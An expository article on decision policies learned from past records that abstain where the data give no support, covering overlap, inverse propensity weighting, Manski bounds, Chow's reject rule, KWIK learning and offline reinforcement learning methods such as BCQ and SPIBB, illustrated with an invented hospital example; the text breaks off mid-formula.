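# Abstaining when data is uninformative: decision policies that decline to act where training data gives no support

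## What it means for data to say nothing about a decision

A decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as a drug to a patient, an advertisement to a visitor or a training course to someone out of work. Statisticians and computer scientists often learn these rules from records of past decisions that hospitals, websites and public agencies already keep, which avoids the expense of new experiments. But these records cover only what people chose to do in the cases that arose, so a policy learned from them eventually meets a case for which they contain no evidence. It can then abstain, which means that it chooses no action and leaves the case to a fallback, which may be an existing rule, a person or a halt.

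### Learning from records of past decisions

A record has at least three parts. The context is what the decision-maker knew before choosing, such as the patient's age and sex. The action is what the decision-maker did, and the reward is a number for how well it turned out (some papers use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed). *Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (Cerulli, 2024) writes a policy as a function π from contexts x to actions, and its value as V(π) = E[Y(π(x))], the average reward Y if everyone received the action that π prescribes. The regret of π is V(π\*) − V(π), the difference in value between the best policy π\* in some stated class and π.

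The past policy is the rule that produced the actions in the records. It could be a written protocol, an earlier version of the software or the habits of forty doctors. The analyst may not know it, and has no reason to think it random, as *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) points out. The propensity is the probability of a given action in a given context under the past policy. Some computer systems log this probability with every decision; otherwise the analyst has to estimate it.

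When a patient takes a drug, the data don't record how she would have fared without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal Inference* (2017) treats it as a problem of missing data: each patient has one potential outcome per treatment, and all but one are missing. Giving her the other treatment next month does not supply the missing outcome, because she will not be in exactly the same state, as *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) observes. Machine learning researchers call this kind of data "bandit feedback", after the slot machine, whose player sees only the payout of the lever he pulled. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) contrasts it with ordinary supervised learning, where the training set holds the correct answer to each example, so any prediction can be scored.

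Analysts can fill in a missing outcome using the outcomes of similar patients who received the other action, but this requires two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that among patients with the same recorded context, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would respond to it. Overlap means that every action had a positive probability in every context, so the propensity of treatment in context x, written e(x), satisfies 0 < e(x) < 1. The support is the set of contexts, or of context-action pairs, that the data can contain. Under overlap, no pair is missing from the support.

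Recording more about each patient makes unconfoundedness easier to believe, because fewer reasons for the doctor's choice stay hidden, but it makes overlap harder to believe, because the record comes closer to predicting that choice. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study a stricter condition called strict overlap, in which e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. They prove that under this condition no classifier can predict the treatment from the context with accuracy above 1 − η. So if software can tell from the chart who got the drug in 95% of cases, strict overlap with η = 0.1 does not hold.

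### Three groups of patients

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a hospital compares a drug with no treatment in three groups of patients.

| Group | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| B | 0 | – | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| C | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In group A, the data include outcomes for both options, and the drug looks better. The propensity of treatment in this group is about 0.4. Nobody in group B took the drug, and the hospital has never seen a patient from group C.

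The cell in group B could be empty for two reasons. Perhaps the drug is dangerous for these patients and no doctor would prescribe it, or perhaps a few doctors would have prescribed it but none happened to in this sample. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate the distinction with a table in which all fifteen people in one stratum took the action. In one imagined population, not taking it was impossible for them. In the other, each person had a 1% chance of not taking it, and the sample was "unlucky", although a sample of fifteen would have an empty cell about 86% of the time. The table is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires background knowledge. The distinction matters because a larger sample will eventually fill a cell that is empty by chance, but not one that is empty because the choice is never made.

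### How a number appears where there are no patients

The usual methods still produce an answer. Inverse propensity weighting, for example, estimates the value of a new policy from the records where the old decision agrees with the new one, and divides each reward by its propensity. The 40 treated patients in group A stand in for all 100, so each counts 2.5 times. If a recovery scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, then across the 200 patients in A and B, "treat everyone" gets 30 × 2.5 = 75 recoveries, or 0.375 per patient. "Treat nobody" gets 0.40, and "treat only group A" has the highest estimate, at 0.475.

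Scoring a recovery as 0 and a failure to recover as −1 changes nothing about the patients or anyone's preferences. Under this coding, "treat only group A" gets −0.525, "treat nobody" gets −0.60, and "treat everyone" has the highest score by a wide margin, −0.125, although no patient in group B has ever taken the drug. Because the sum includes no treated patients from group B, that half of the policy contributes zero, which was the worst possible score under the old coding but is the best possible under the new one.

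Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove the general version in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. The error of the weighted estimate equals the expected reward on the untried actions, and it does not shrink even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried actions 60% of the time, and each is worth −1, then its score omits −0.6 and the two policies tie. The reward range also mattered in their experiments, where shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made the policies learned by plain weighting much worse. In the form that Zivich and colleagues use, the estimator divides by zero at an empty cell, which at least makes the problem visible.

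The other common method fits a model of the outcome and uses its predictions. Suppose the model assumes that the drug adds the same number of percentage points to the recovery rate in every group. It adds 15 in group A, so the model predicts that 35% of group B would recover with the drug. If the model assumes instead that the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by the same factor in every group (it doubles them in group A), the prediction is 33%. Both predictions take the drug's effect from group A and assume how it carries over to group B. The records are equally consistent with any recovery rate from 0 to 100% for group B with the drug. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) equates this kind of extrapolation with assuming, with certainty, that the fitted model is true where there is no data.

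The error can reverse a decision. Cerulli illustrates a case with two actions in which the records for one stop at a certain value of the context. Past that point, a straight line extended from those records ranks that action below the other, but the true curve is higher and ranks it above. More flexible models have the same problem. When Zivich and colleagues estimated propensities in their small table with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the result depended on the minimum number of people allowed in each final branch. With a minimum of ten, the forest gave probabilities close to those of a simple logistic model. With five, it could estimate a probability of zero, which again led to division by zero. The larger branches avoided this by pooling the empty cell with its neighbours, which is also an assumption.

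*Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) distinguishes interpolation, where the missing cases lie between recorded ones, from extrapolation beyond the edge of the data, which is much harder. If group C were patients in their fifties, and there were plenty of records for people in their forties and sixties, a smooth curve through those records might give a reasonable estimate. The same curve would be much less reliable for patients in their nineties. A formal test by King and Zeng checks whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The test becomes less useful as the number of features grows, because with enough features nearly every patient falls outside the hull. In a simulation in *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), fewer and fewer cases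 passed as features were added, even though the treated and untreated groups came from identical distributions.

### Four situations that look alike

Groups B and C both lack support in the data. Group B is a familiar context with an untried action. The hospital knows how these patients do without treatment, but not how one drug affects them. Group C is an unfamiliar context, so the hospital can only guess how these patients would do, even without treatment.

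People can also be unsure because two options are nearly equal or because individual outcomes are hard to predict, and neither has anything to do with missing support. Suppose a group has 10,000 patients treated with a drug and 10,000 untreated, of whom 60.1% and 60.0% recover. Nobody can say with confidence which option is better, but the choice hardly matters because the true gap is very unlikely to exceed two percentage points. In another group of the same size, suppose 55% recover with the drug and 45% without it. The decision is easy, even though each patient's outcome is close to a coin toss and more records of the same kind would not make it more predictable.

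Researchers usually sort these cases into two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use "aleatoric" for randomness in the outcome itself, as in a coin toss, and "epistemic" for uncertainty from lack of knowledge, as when someone has to guess the meaning of a Swahili word. Both guesses may be fifty-fifty, but a dictionary can resolve only the second. By these definitions, noisy outcomes are aleatoric and groups B and C are epistemic, but the near tie doesn't fit either category well. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories can't cover everything researchers want to measure. They propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision, as the loss one expects from the best available action under one's current beliefs. Considering losses at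 least clarifies the near tie, where choosing the wrong option adds almost no loss.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove. Group A fits that definition well. Its gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 9, so the drug could still be useless there, and a few hundred more patients would settle the matter. Group B does not fit if doctors never prescribe the drug to such patients. Another thousand records from the same hospital would all be of untreated people, so reducing the uncertainty would require different data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this point with a small example. All training data come from one place, where the outcome is a fair coin toss. At a second place, the outcome equals a hidden bit that has no influence on outcomes at the first. A million records from the first place leave the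 hidden bit exactly as uncertain as before, but one observation from the second place reveals it. In a noisier version, where a small fraction of the records come from the second place, the sample has to grow roughly in inverse proportion to that fraction before it helps.

Missing support is also hard to detect from a model's own outputs. A common warning signal is disagreement among several models trained separately on the same data. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on the noisy construction, where the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, as all eight converged on the same hedged forecast. The set-up is artificial and the networks are tiny, but the result shows that agreement among models does not prove that they rest on any evidence.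 Researchers also disagree about what such a signal should measure. *Position* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its candidate models down to two, and shows that respectable definitions disagree on whether its epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest or close to zero. Another definition ignores the candidates and measures how far the case lies from well-established data.

Confusing the four situations can lead a policy to refer the wrong cases to the doctor. A policy that refers every case with an unpredictable outcome will send her thousands of patients for whom the right choice is plain, and one that refers every near tie will waste her time on choices that don't matter. A policy that relies on disagreement among models may fail to refer group B.

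### Extrapolating, assuming the worst, abstaining

With fixed records, a policy can respond to missing support in three ways. It can extrapolate, which in group B means giving the drug because the estimated recovery rate of 33 or 35% is higher than the 20% who recover untreated. It can be pessimistic and rank actions by a lower bound on their value. With no records of the drug in group B, its bound is zero, so the group stays untreated. In group C both bounds are zero, so the ranking doesn't favor either option. Finally, the policy can abstain and pass the patient on.

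Sachdeva and colleagues compared several methods of the first two sorts on data about credit-card fraud and on a set of labelled images, which they turned into simulated decision records. They created gaps by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Banning untried actions did poorly, and they suggest this was probably because the best action was often among those banned. Assigning untried actions the worst possible reward tended to do better. Predicting their rewards by regression did better still, until the experimenters withheld input features from the regression and made it less accurate. They recommended capping the share of a policy's choices that can go to untried actions. These results are evidence against always avoiding untried actions, but the setting favours taking risks, since a wrong guess about an image only lowers the accuracy score and harms nobody. Every method in the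 comparison also had to choose some action. Even a policy that bans untried actions does not abstain, since in group B it would always select "no treatment", the only option left.

When new trials are possible, they can supply the missing data. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, use old records for the actions those records cover and run live experiments only for the rest. Such experiments are reasonable for film recommendations, but they are out of the question if doctors avoided the drug in group B because it is dangerous there.

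### What happens after the policy abstains

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty might not matter at all to someone who is forced to decide. It starts to matter once that person can refuse or delay. Refusing is easy when analyzing past studies. For an action that is impossible in some stratum, Zivich and colleagues list redefining the target population as one remedy, so that the study's conclusions don't cover those people. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) builds the refusal into the estimator, a decision tree that identifies the subgroups without overlap by their features, so that readers can see whom the conclusions leave out. A clinic can't leave people out in this way, because it still has to decide what to do for the patient from group B.

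The value of an abstaining policy therefore depends on what happens after it abstains. Let μ(a, x) be the average reward of action a in context x, f(x) the average reward under the fallback, and c the reward lost by using the fallback. The policy's average reward is μ(π(x), x) where it acts and f(x) − c where it abstains, so abstaining beats an action a only if f(x) − c is larger than μ(a, x). If the fallback in group B is the hospital's current practice, nobody gets the drug and 20% recover, the same result as under pessimism. A specialist who knows of a trial elsewhere might do better. If abstaining causes a delay that halves the chance of recovery, only 10% recover, which is ten fewer patients in every hundred than under the untreated care whose results the hospital already knew.

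Group C is harder because the fallback has no track record there either. A doctor who has never seen such a patient is also extrapolating, but she can get information that the records lack by examining the patient, asking questions and calling a colleague. Simply halting provides no such information, and it has consequences of its own. For example, an infusion pump that stops on an unfamiliar reading also stops delivering the drug.

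## Refusing to predict and bounding the unobserved, 1957 to 2015

Researchers studied the penalty for handing over a case long before they learned policies from records. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision. He assigned weights to misreading, rejecting and correctly reading a character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

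### Chow's rule

Suppose the loss is 1 for a misreading, 0 for a correct reading and c for a rejection, perhaps because a clerk has to look at the mark. If the most likely character has probability p, reading the mark as that character has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore read the mark only if 1 − p is at most c, which means p must be at least 1 − c. Chow returned to this rule in 1970 to study how errors fall as rejections rise.

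When c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The machine reads a clear mark that is a 7 with probability 0.95. It sends the clerk a smudged mark that is a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, because guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 and using the clerk has a loss of only 0.2. In a batch of 90 such clear marks and 10 such smudged ones, reading everything gives an expected total loss of 7.5, and rejecting the smudged ones lowers it to 6.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with two classes, the machine doesn't need exact probabilities to do this, since 0.88 and 0.96 are both above 0.8 and lead to the same decision.

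But the probability must still be on the correct side of the threshold. Chow assumed that the designer already knew the statistics of the noise, so p was correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when a model estimates p from data and gets it somewhat wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which still relies on the model's own probabilities.

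### Confidence where there are no examples

Those probabilities can be badly wrong away from the training data. Suppose a logistic model, fitted to patients between 40 and 60, puts the risk of a complication at 50% for a patient of 50 and adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each additional year of age. At 60 the risk is 73%, so with c = 0.2 the rule declines to predict. At 90 the model gives 98%, so the rule predicts a complication, although nobody in the records was older than 60.

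*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model can't recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity. A separate filter that compares each input with the training data can handle novelty, but it can't identify the familiar inputs on which the model makes mistakes.

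Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule when both kinds of input occur. Let P_in(x) be the density of training inputs at x, P_out(x) the density of unfamiliar inputs, c_in the cost of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The system should reject x if

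(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p(x)) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in,

and it should always reject x if P_in(x) = 0, whatever the value of p(x). Setting c_out to zero removes the second term and gives back Chow's rule, with a threshold that depends on c_in. With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, an input with p = 0.98 that is equally likely to come from either source scores 0.312, so the system rejects it. An input with p = 0.9 in a region without unfamiliar inputs scores only 0.06, and the system accepts it.

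However, designers rarely have a sample from P_out, and confidence is a poor substitute for one. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are equally likely and one class is missing from the training data. With ten known classes, the model gives each a probability of 0.1, whether the chance of the missing class is 1% or 99%. Any confidence threshold therefore makes the same decision in both cases.

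Chow's rule is also a poor guide to treatment because an outcome can be hard to predict even when the decision is easy. In group A of the hospital example, 75% of patients recover with the drug and 60% without it. With c = 0.2, the rule abstains from predicting either outcome, even though the records cover both options. In group B, nobody has tried the drug, but the rule still makes a prediction for untreated patients because 80% of them fail to recover, which is just enough.

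### Bounds that assume nothing about the doctors

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, kept the missing outcomes in the calculation as unknown quantities. Write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the drug, scored 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) sets out the decomposition behind his bounds:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | treated] · P(treated) + E[Y(1) | untreated] · P(untreated).

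The records supply everything on the right except E[Y(1) | untreated], the recovery rate that the untreated patients would have had with the drug. Manski's worst-case bounds come from replacing it with its lowest and highest possible values.

In group A, the treated patients contribute 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 to the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. The other 60% could all have recovered with the drug or all have failed to, which adds between 0 and 0.60, so the rate would lie between 0.30 and 0.90. The same calculation without the drug gives 0.36 to 0.76. Subtracting the second range from the first, the effect of the drug lies between −0.46 and 0.54.

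With a binary outcome, this last interval always has a width of 1, because each patient has one unobserved outcome. It also always contains zero. In a worked example in *Partial Identification*, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.70 and the true effect is 0.27.

Nobody in group B took the drug, so P(treated) is zero and the recovery rate with the drug could be anywhere between 0 and 1, a range we could have given without the records. If the loss from a decision is the share of patients who fail to recover, the upper limit on the loss from giving the drug is 1, the worst possible value. This limit is uninformative because it is true whatever happens.

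More records of the same kind do not narrow the bounds. If the hospital collects records from 10,000 patients in group A instead of 100, with the same proportions, the sampling error of the lower bound falls from about 4.6 percentage points to about 0.5. The bounds stay at 0.30 and 0.90 because 60% of the patients still have no outcome with the drug. In group B, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however many untreated patients the hospital records.

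Under the added assumption of unconfoundedness, the treated patients in group A can stand in for the untreated ones, and the range from 0.30 to 0.90 shrinks to the single value 0.75, apart from sampling error. Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2024), in *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness*, allow weaker versions of this assumption by using a number to limit how far the choice of treatment may depend on unrecorded factors. As this number grows, their bounds widen until they equal the no-assumption bounds. Group B has no treated patients, so its range is still 0 to 1 even under full unconfoundedness.

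The bounds also explain why the assessment of "treat everyone" under inverse propensity weighting changed with the scoring. If groups A and B are equally large and unconfoundedness holds, the policy's value is between 0.375 and 0.875 when a recovery scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The weighted estimate was at the bottom of this range with that scoring, but at the top of the corresponding range when a failure scored −1.

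Manski's bounds describe what the records imply but do not determine a decision. A cautious hospital might act only when the worst case for one option is better than the best case for the other. The effect interval always contains zero, so this rule would abstain on every patient in both groups. Ranking the options by their lower bounds does produce a decision, but it penalises rare options, because each lower bound is the share of all patients who received that option and recovered. In group A, this ranking puts no treatment, at 0.36, above the drug, at 0.30. A policy that acts in group A and abstains in group B needs some assumption about how the doctors chose treatments.

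### Learners that answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined KWIK learning, in which a program may decline to predict but may not guess. The program starts with a class of functions that includes the true one. At each step it receives an adversarially chosen input and must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then observes the output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure may be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound.

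Their main example is a traveller on a network of roads. Three numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights w = [1, 2, 0] that the traveller does not know. After one trip, he has learned that a road described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A road described by [0, 1, 1] must then cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, because [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. A road described by [0, 0, 1] could cost anything, because its vector is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, so the learner answers "I don't know".

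In general, the learner answers only if the new input lies in the span of earlier inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. Each "I don't know" adds a new direction to the span, so with d numbers per input this can happen at most d times. Ordinary regression would have made a prediction instead. The weights [1, 1, 1] also fit the first trip perfectly, but they predict 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12, so a traveller who trusted them would keep taking the middle route.

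The guarantee depends on the costs being linear. Suppose a hospital applies the span test to a quantity it believes changes linearly with age, and has noiseless measurements at ages 40 and 60. Two points determine a line, so the learner never again answers "I don't know", even for a patient of 95. If the true curve bends after 60, that answer is wrong, and the learner cannot detect the error. Li and colleagues listed the case where the true function lies outside the assumed class as an open problem.

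Weaker assumptions lead to more refusals. In another example from the paper, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons, a learner that memorises outcomes may need to decline 1,024 times, once for each possible group. A learner that assumes there is one instigator and one peacemaker needs at most 90 refusals, because each refusal rules out at least one of the 90 possible pairs. Noise also adds refusals. To estimate a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the paper's bound allows about 738 "I don't know" answers, whereas Group A has only 40 treated patients.

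What follows a refusal is the harder problem for a policy learned from fixed records. In KWIK learning, the program observes the missing output after it refuses. But if the policy answers "I don't know" about the drug in group B and the fallback is no treatment, the hospital observes another untreated patient. The policy then gives the same answer for each later patient, so the number of refusals has no limit. Li and colleagues designed the framework for learners that can explore. In their road example, the traveller provisionally assumes that the unknown road costs nothing, which encourages him to try it, but making the same assumption about an untested drug would be reckless.

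Without new outcomes, one could still abstain wherever the functions that fit the records disagree. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that this can mean abstaining on every case, even when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They instead use Chow's fixed penalty for abstaining, α, and choose abstentions to minimize the average loss under the worst function that fits the training data. If 10% of new cases fall in "blind spots" that the training data never cover, the expected loss is at most 0.1α plus a term that shrinks with more data, which is much better than abstaining everywhere. However, the method needs a batch of new cases in advance, and the classification guarantee assumes noiseless labels. The guarantee also limits only the average loss over the batch, so a confident error on a particular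 patient is still possible.

### Dropping people from the study

Economists who estimate average treatment effects had a more practical problem, because a few people with extreme propensities can make an estimate very imprecise. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, looked for the part of a sample in which the average effect can be estimated most precisely. The final version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), recommends discarding, as a rule of thumb, everyone whose estimated propensity is outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

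Extreme propensities make estimates of a treatment's effect less precise. In a group of n patients with treatment propensity e and outcome variance σ² under both options, the difference between the treated and untreated averages has a variance of about σ²/(n·e(1 − e)). This is 4σ²/n at e = 0.5, about 11σ²/n at e = 0.1, and about 101σ²/n at e = 0.01.

The rule would keep group A and drop group B, so the estimated improvement of 15 percentage points would apply only to group A. The title of the 2006 draft refers to this change as moving the goalposts. The tradeoff is reasonable for a research article as long as readers know which group the estimate covers.

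A hospital could turn the rule into a policy that abstains whenever the propensity is extreme, but the propensity is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about a patient. If 5% of a group of 100,000 took the drug, the records contain 5,000 treated patients, enough to estimate their recovery rate with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. The rule drops this group but keeps a group of ten patients of whom four took the drug. Trimming also doesn't specify a treatment for the people it removes. Existing practice is an obvious fallback, since an extreme propensity means doctors nearly always made the same choice, but their agreement doesn't show that the choice was right.

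### Keeping the old policy unless a test certifies the new one

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built the fallback into the learning algorithm. The method takes records of whole sequences of decisions and returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the user can keep the old policy. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the old policy, and a probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below this minimum must be at most δ.

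The method uses a fifth of the records to search for one promising candidate and saves the rest for a single test. If it tested two candidates on the same data and returned any that passed, the chance of a wrong approval could be as high as 2δ, where δ is the limit for one test. In the test, it multiplies the total reward of each recorded sequence by the probability of the sequence's actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. It then uses these weighted rewards to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward. One of the methods for computing this bound comes from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The candidate passes if the bound reaches the required minimum.

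Suppose the candidate in the hospital example is "treat only group A". Its estimated value is 0.475, against 0.43 for current practice in groups A and B together. If 160 of the 200 patients are saved for the test, with the same proportions among them, the one-sided 95% lower bound from a t-test is about 0.36. This is below 0.43, so the hospital keeps its current practice. If the estimates stayed the same, the candidate would need roughly 1,100 test patients to pass. Longer sequences require more data because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a ten-step sequence, that record gets a weight of 1,024.

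Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The version with the fewest assumptions never changed the policy with 50 recorded runs, but it found improvements with 900. Versions that rely on approximations needed fewer runs. In the incremental experiments, the algorithm kept collecting data with its improved policies. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car, compared with the 5% allowed, and there were none on the other two test problems.

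This test is more cautious when the data doesn't support an action. The method scales total rewards to between 0 and 1, so untried actions always count as the worst case, and "treat everyone" would fail in the hospital example.

A policy can pass the test and still give some patients a drug untried in their group, because the test depends only on the average outcome. Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the software can only apply one rule to both. "Treat everyone" scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 even if we count no recoveries in group B, while current practice scores 0.614. With enough records the policy passes, and the certificate is correct, because patients would do better on average even if the drug stopped everyone in group B from recovering. But in that case, the 20% of group B who now recover untreated would no longer recover.

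The hospital could test each group separately, but each test would have fewer records and its own chance of a wrong approval. Thomas and colleagues originally put the chance of at least one error over k rounds of their algorithm at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, and the same bound applies to k separate groups. With δ = 0.05 and twenty groups, the bound is 1. Stricter tests would lower it but require even more records per group, and the drug could never pass in group B.

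## Offline reinforcement learning learns to avoid untried actions, 2017 to 2020

The test that Thomas and colleagues proposed needs more data as sequences of decisions get longer, because its weights multiply. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, avoids these weights by working through a sequence one step at a time. Researchers in this field call the context a state. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Each record now also includes the next state, s′. For each record, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

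r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward and the maximum is over all actions a′, including those that nobody ever took in s′.

### How one bad estimate spreads

Suppose a hospital decides whether to send a patient home or admit her and, if it admits her, whether to give her a drug. Half of the patients sent home recover, so sending a patient home has an expected reward of 0.5. Of those admitted, 40% recover without the drug. No admitted patient has ever received the drug, and only 10% would recover with it, but a neural network that extrapolates from other patients predicts that 90% would.

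With γ = 0.9, the target for admission is 0.9 × max(0.4, 0.9) = 0.81. Admission now looks better than sending the patient home, so the learned policy admits everyone and gives them the drug, and 10% recover. With the correct value for the drug, the target would have been 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the policy would have sent patients home.

The hospital has plenty of records for both options at the first visit, so a check of the data behind that decision would find nothing wrong. More records of the same kind would leave the target at 0.81. A policy that could act while it learned would give the drug to a few patients, observe the bad results and correct the estimate.

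Taking the maximum of the estimated values also favours overestimates. If the network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the value of each of ten untried actions, and the errors are independent, it will overestimate at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

Estimates can even grow without limit. Suppose a recorded action leads back to the same state with no reward, and the network's estimate for some untried action there is always 20% higher than its estimate for the recorded one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the recorded action is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times its current estimate. After 100 updates, an initial estimate of 0.01 grows to 22, although the true value is zero.

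Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset held a million steps from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, so the data covered a wide range of behaviour. Another held a million steps from an expert. In both cases, the new agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's data, it soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their values.

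In their third and most informative experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm and learned from the same records at the same time, but only one of them chose the recorded actions. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's were stable. Only the first agent could try the actions it overrated and see what happened.

Fujimoto and colleagues identify two causes besides missing state-action pairs. When an action has few records, the next states in those records may be unrepresentative. Training also fits the value network most closely to the states and actions with the most records, which may not be the ones the new policy visits.

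### BCQ: choosing among actions that resemble the data

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that someone took in s′. On the ward, the only recorded option is no drug, so the target for admission is 0.36 and the policy sends patients home. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as the past policy from any recorded state, provided that the records contain whole sequences and that each action always has the same result. Most of medicine does not meet the second condition. If only one ward patient had received the drug and happened to recover, the rule would allow the drug and estimate its recovery rate at 100%.

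A robot almost never repeats a motor command exactly, so for continuous actions the method has to accept commands similar to recorded ones. The full algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative network to imitate the recorded actions in each state. To choose an action, BCQ samples n candidates from this network, adjusts each by at most Φ using a second network, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

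BCQ also trains two value networks and replaces the usual estimate in the target with

λ · (the lower of the two estimates) + (1 − λ) · (the higher one).

When λ is above one half, disagreement between the networks lowers the target, which steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

In the experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the past policy on every task. When trained on data from an expert who acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest of the time, BCQ did far better than that expert. On clean expert data, plain imitation did best. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, the existing batch methods failed to outperform the past policy when a single policy had produced all the data.

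### SPIBB: copying the past policy where records are few

A single lucky record can mislead the simple version of BCQ. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) instead set a minimum number of records, N. If a state-action pair has fewer than N records, their method, SPIBB, gives the action the same probability as the past policy did. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action that has at least N records.

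In the invented state below, N is 20. The past policy took action 3 in only 15 records, so SPIBB keeps that action's probability at 0.15 despite its high estimated value.

| Action | Records | Past policy | Estimated value | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

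The algorithm builds a model of the environment from the frequencies in the records, estimates the value of each action in that model, reassigns the probabilities as in the table, and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. The last column shows a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that this variant performed better in experiments, although only the strict version has a safety proof.

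SPIBB's decisions depend heavily on N. In group A of the earlier hospital example, 40 patients took the drug and 60 did not. With N = 40, SPIBB gives the drug to everyone in the group. With N = 50, 40 records are too few, so SPIBB gives the drug to a random 40% of patients, the same share as the doctors did.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the past one by at most

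(4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)),

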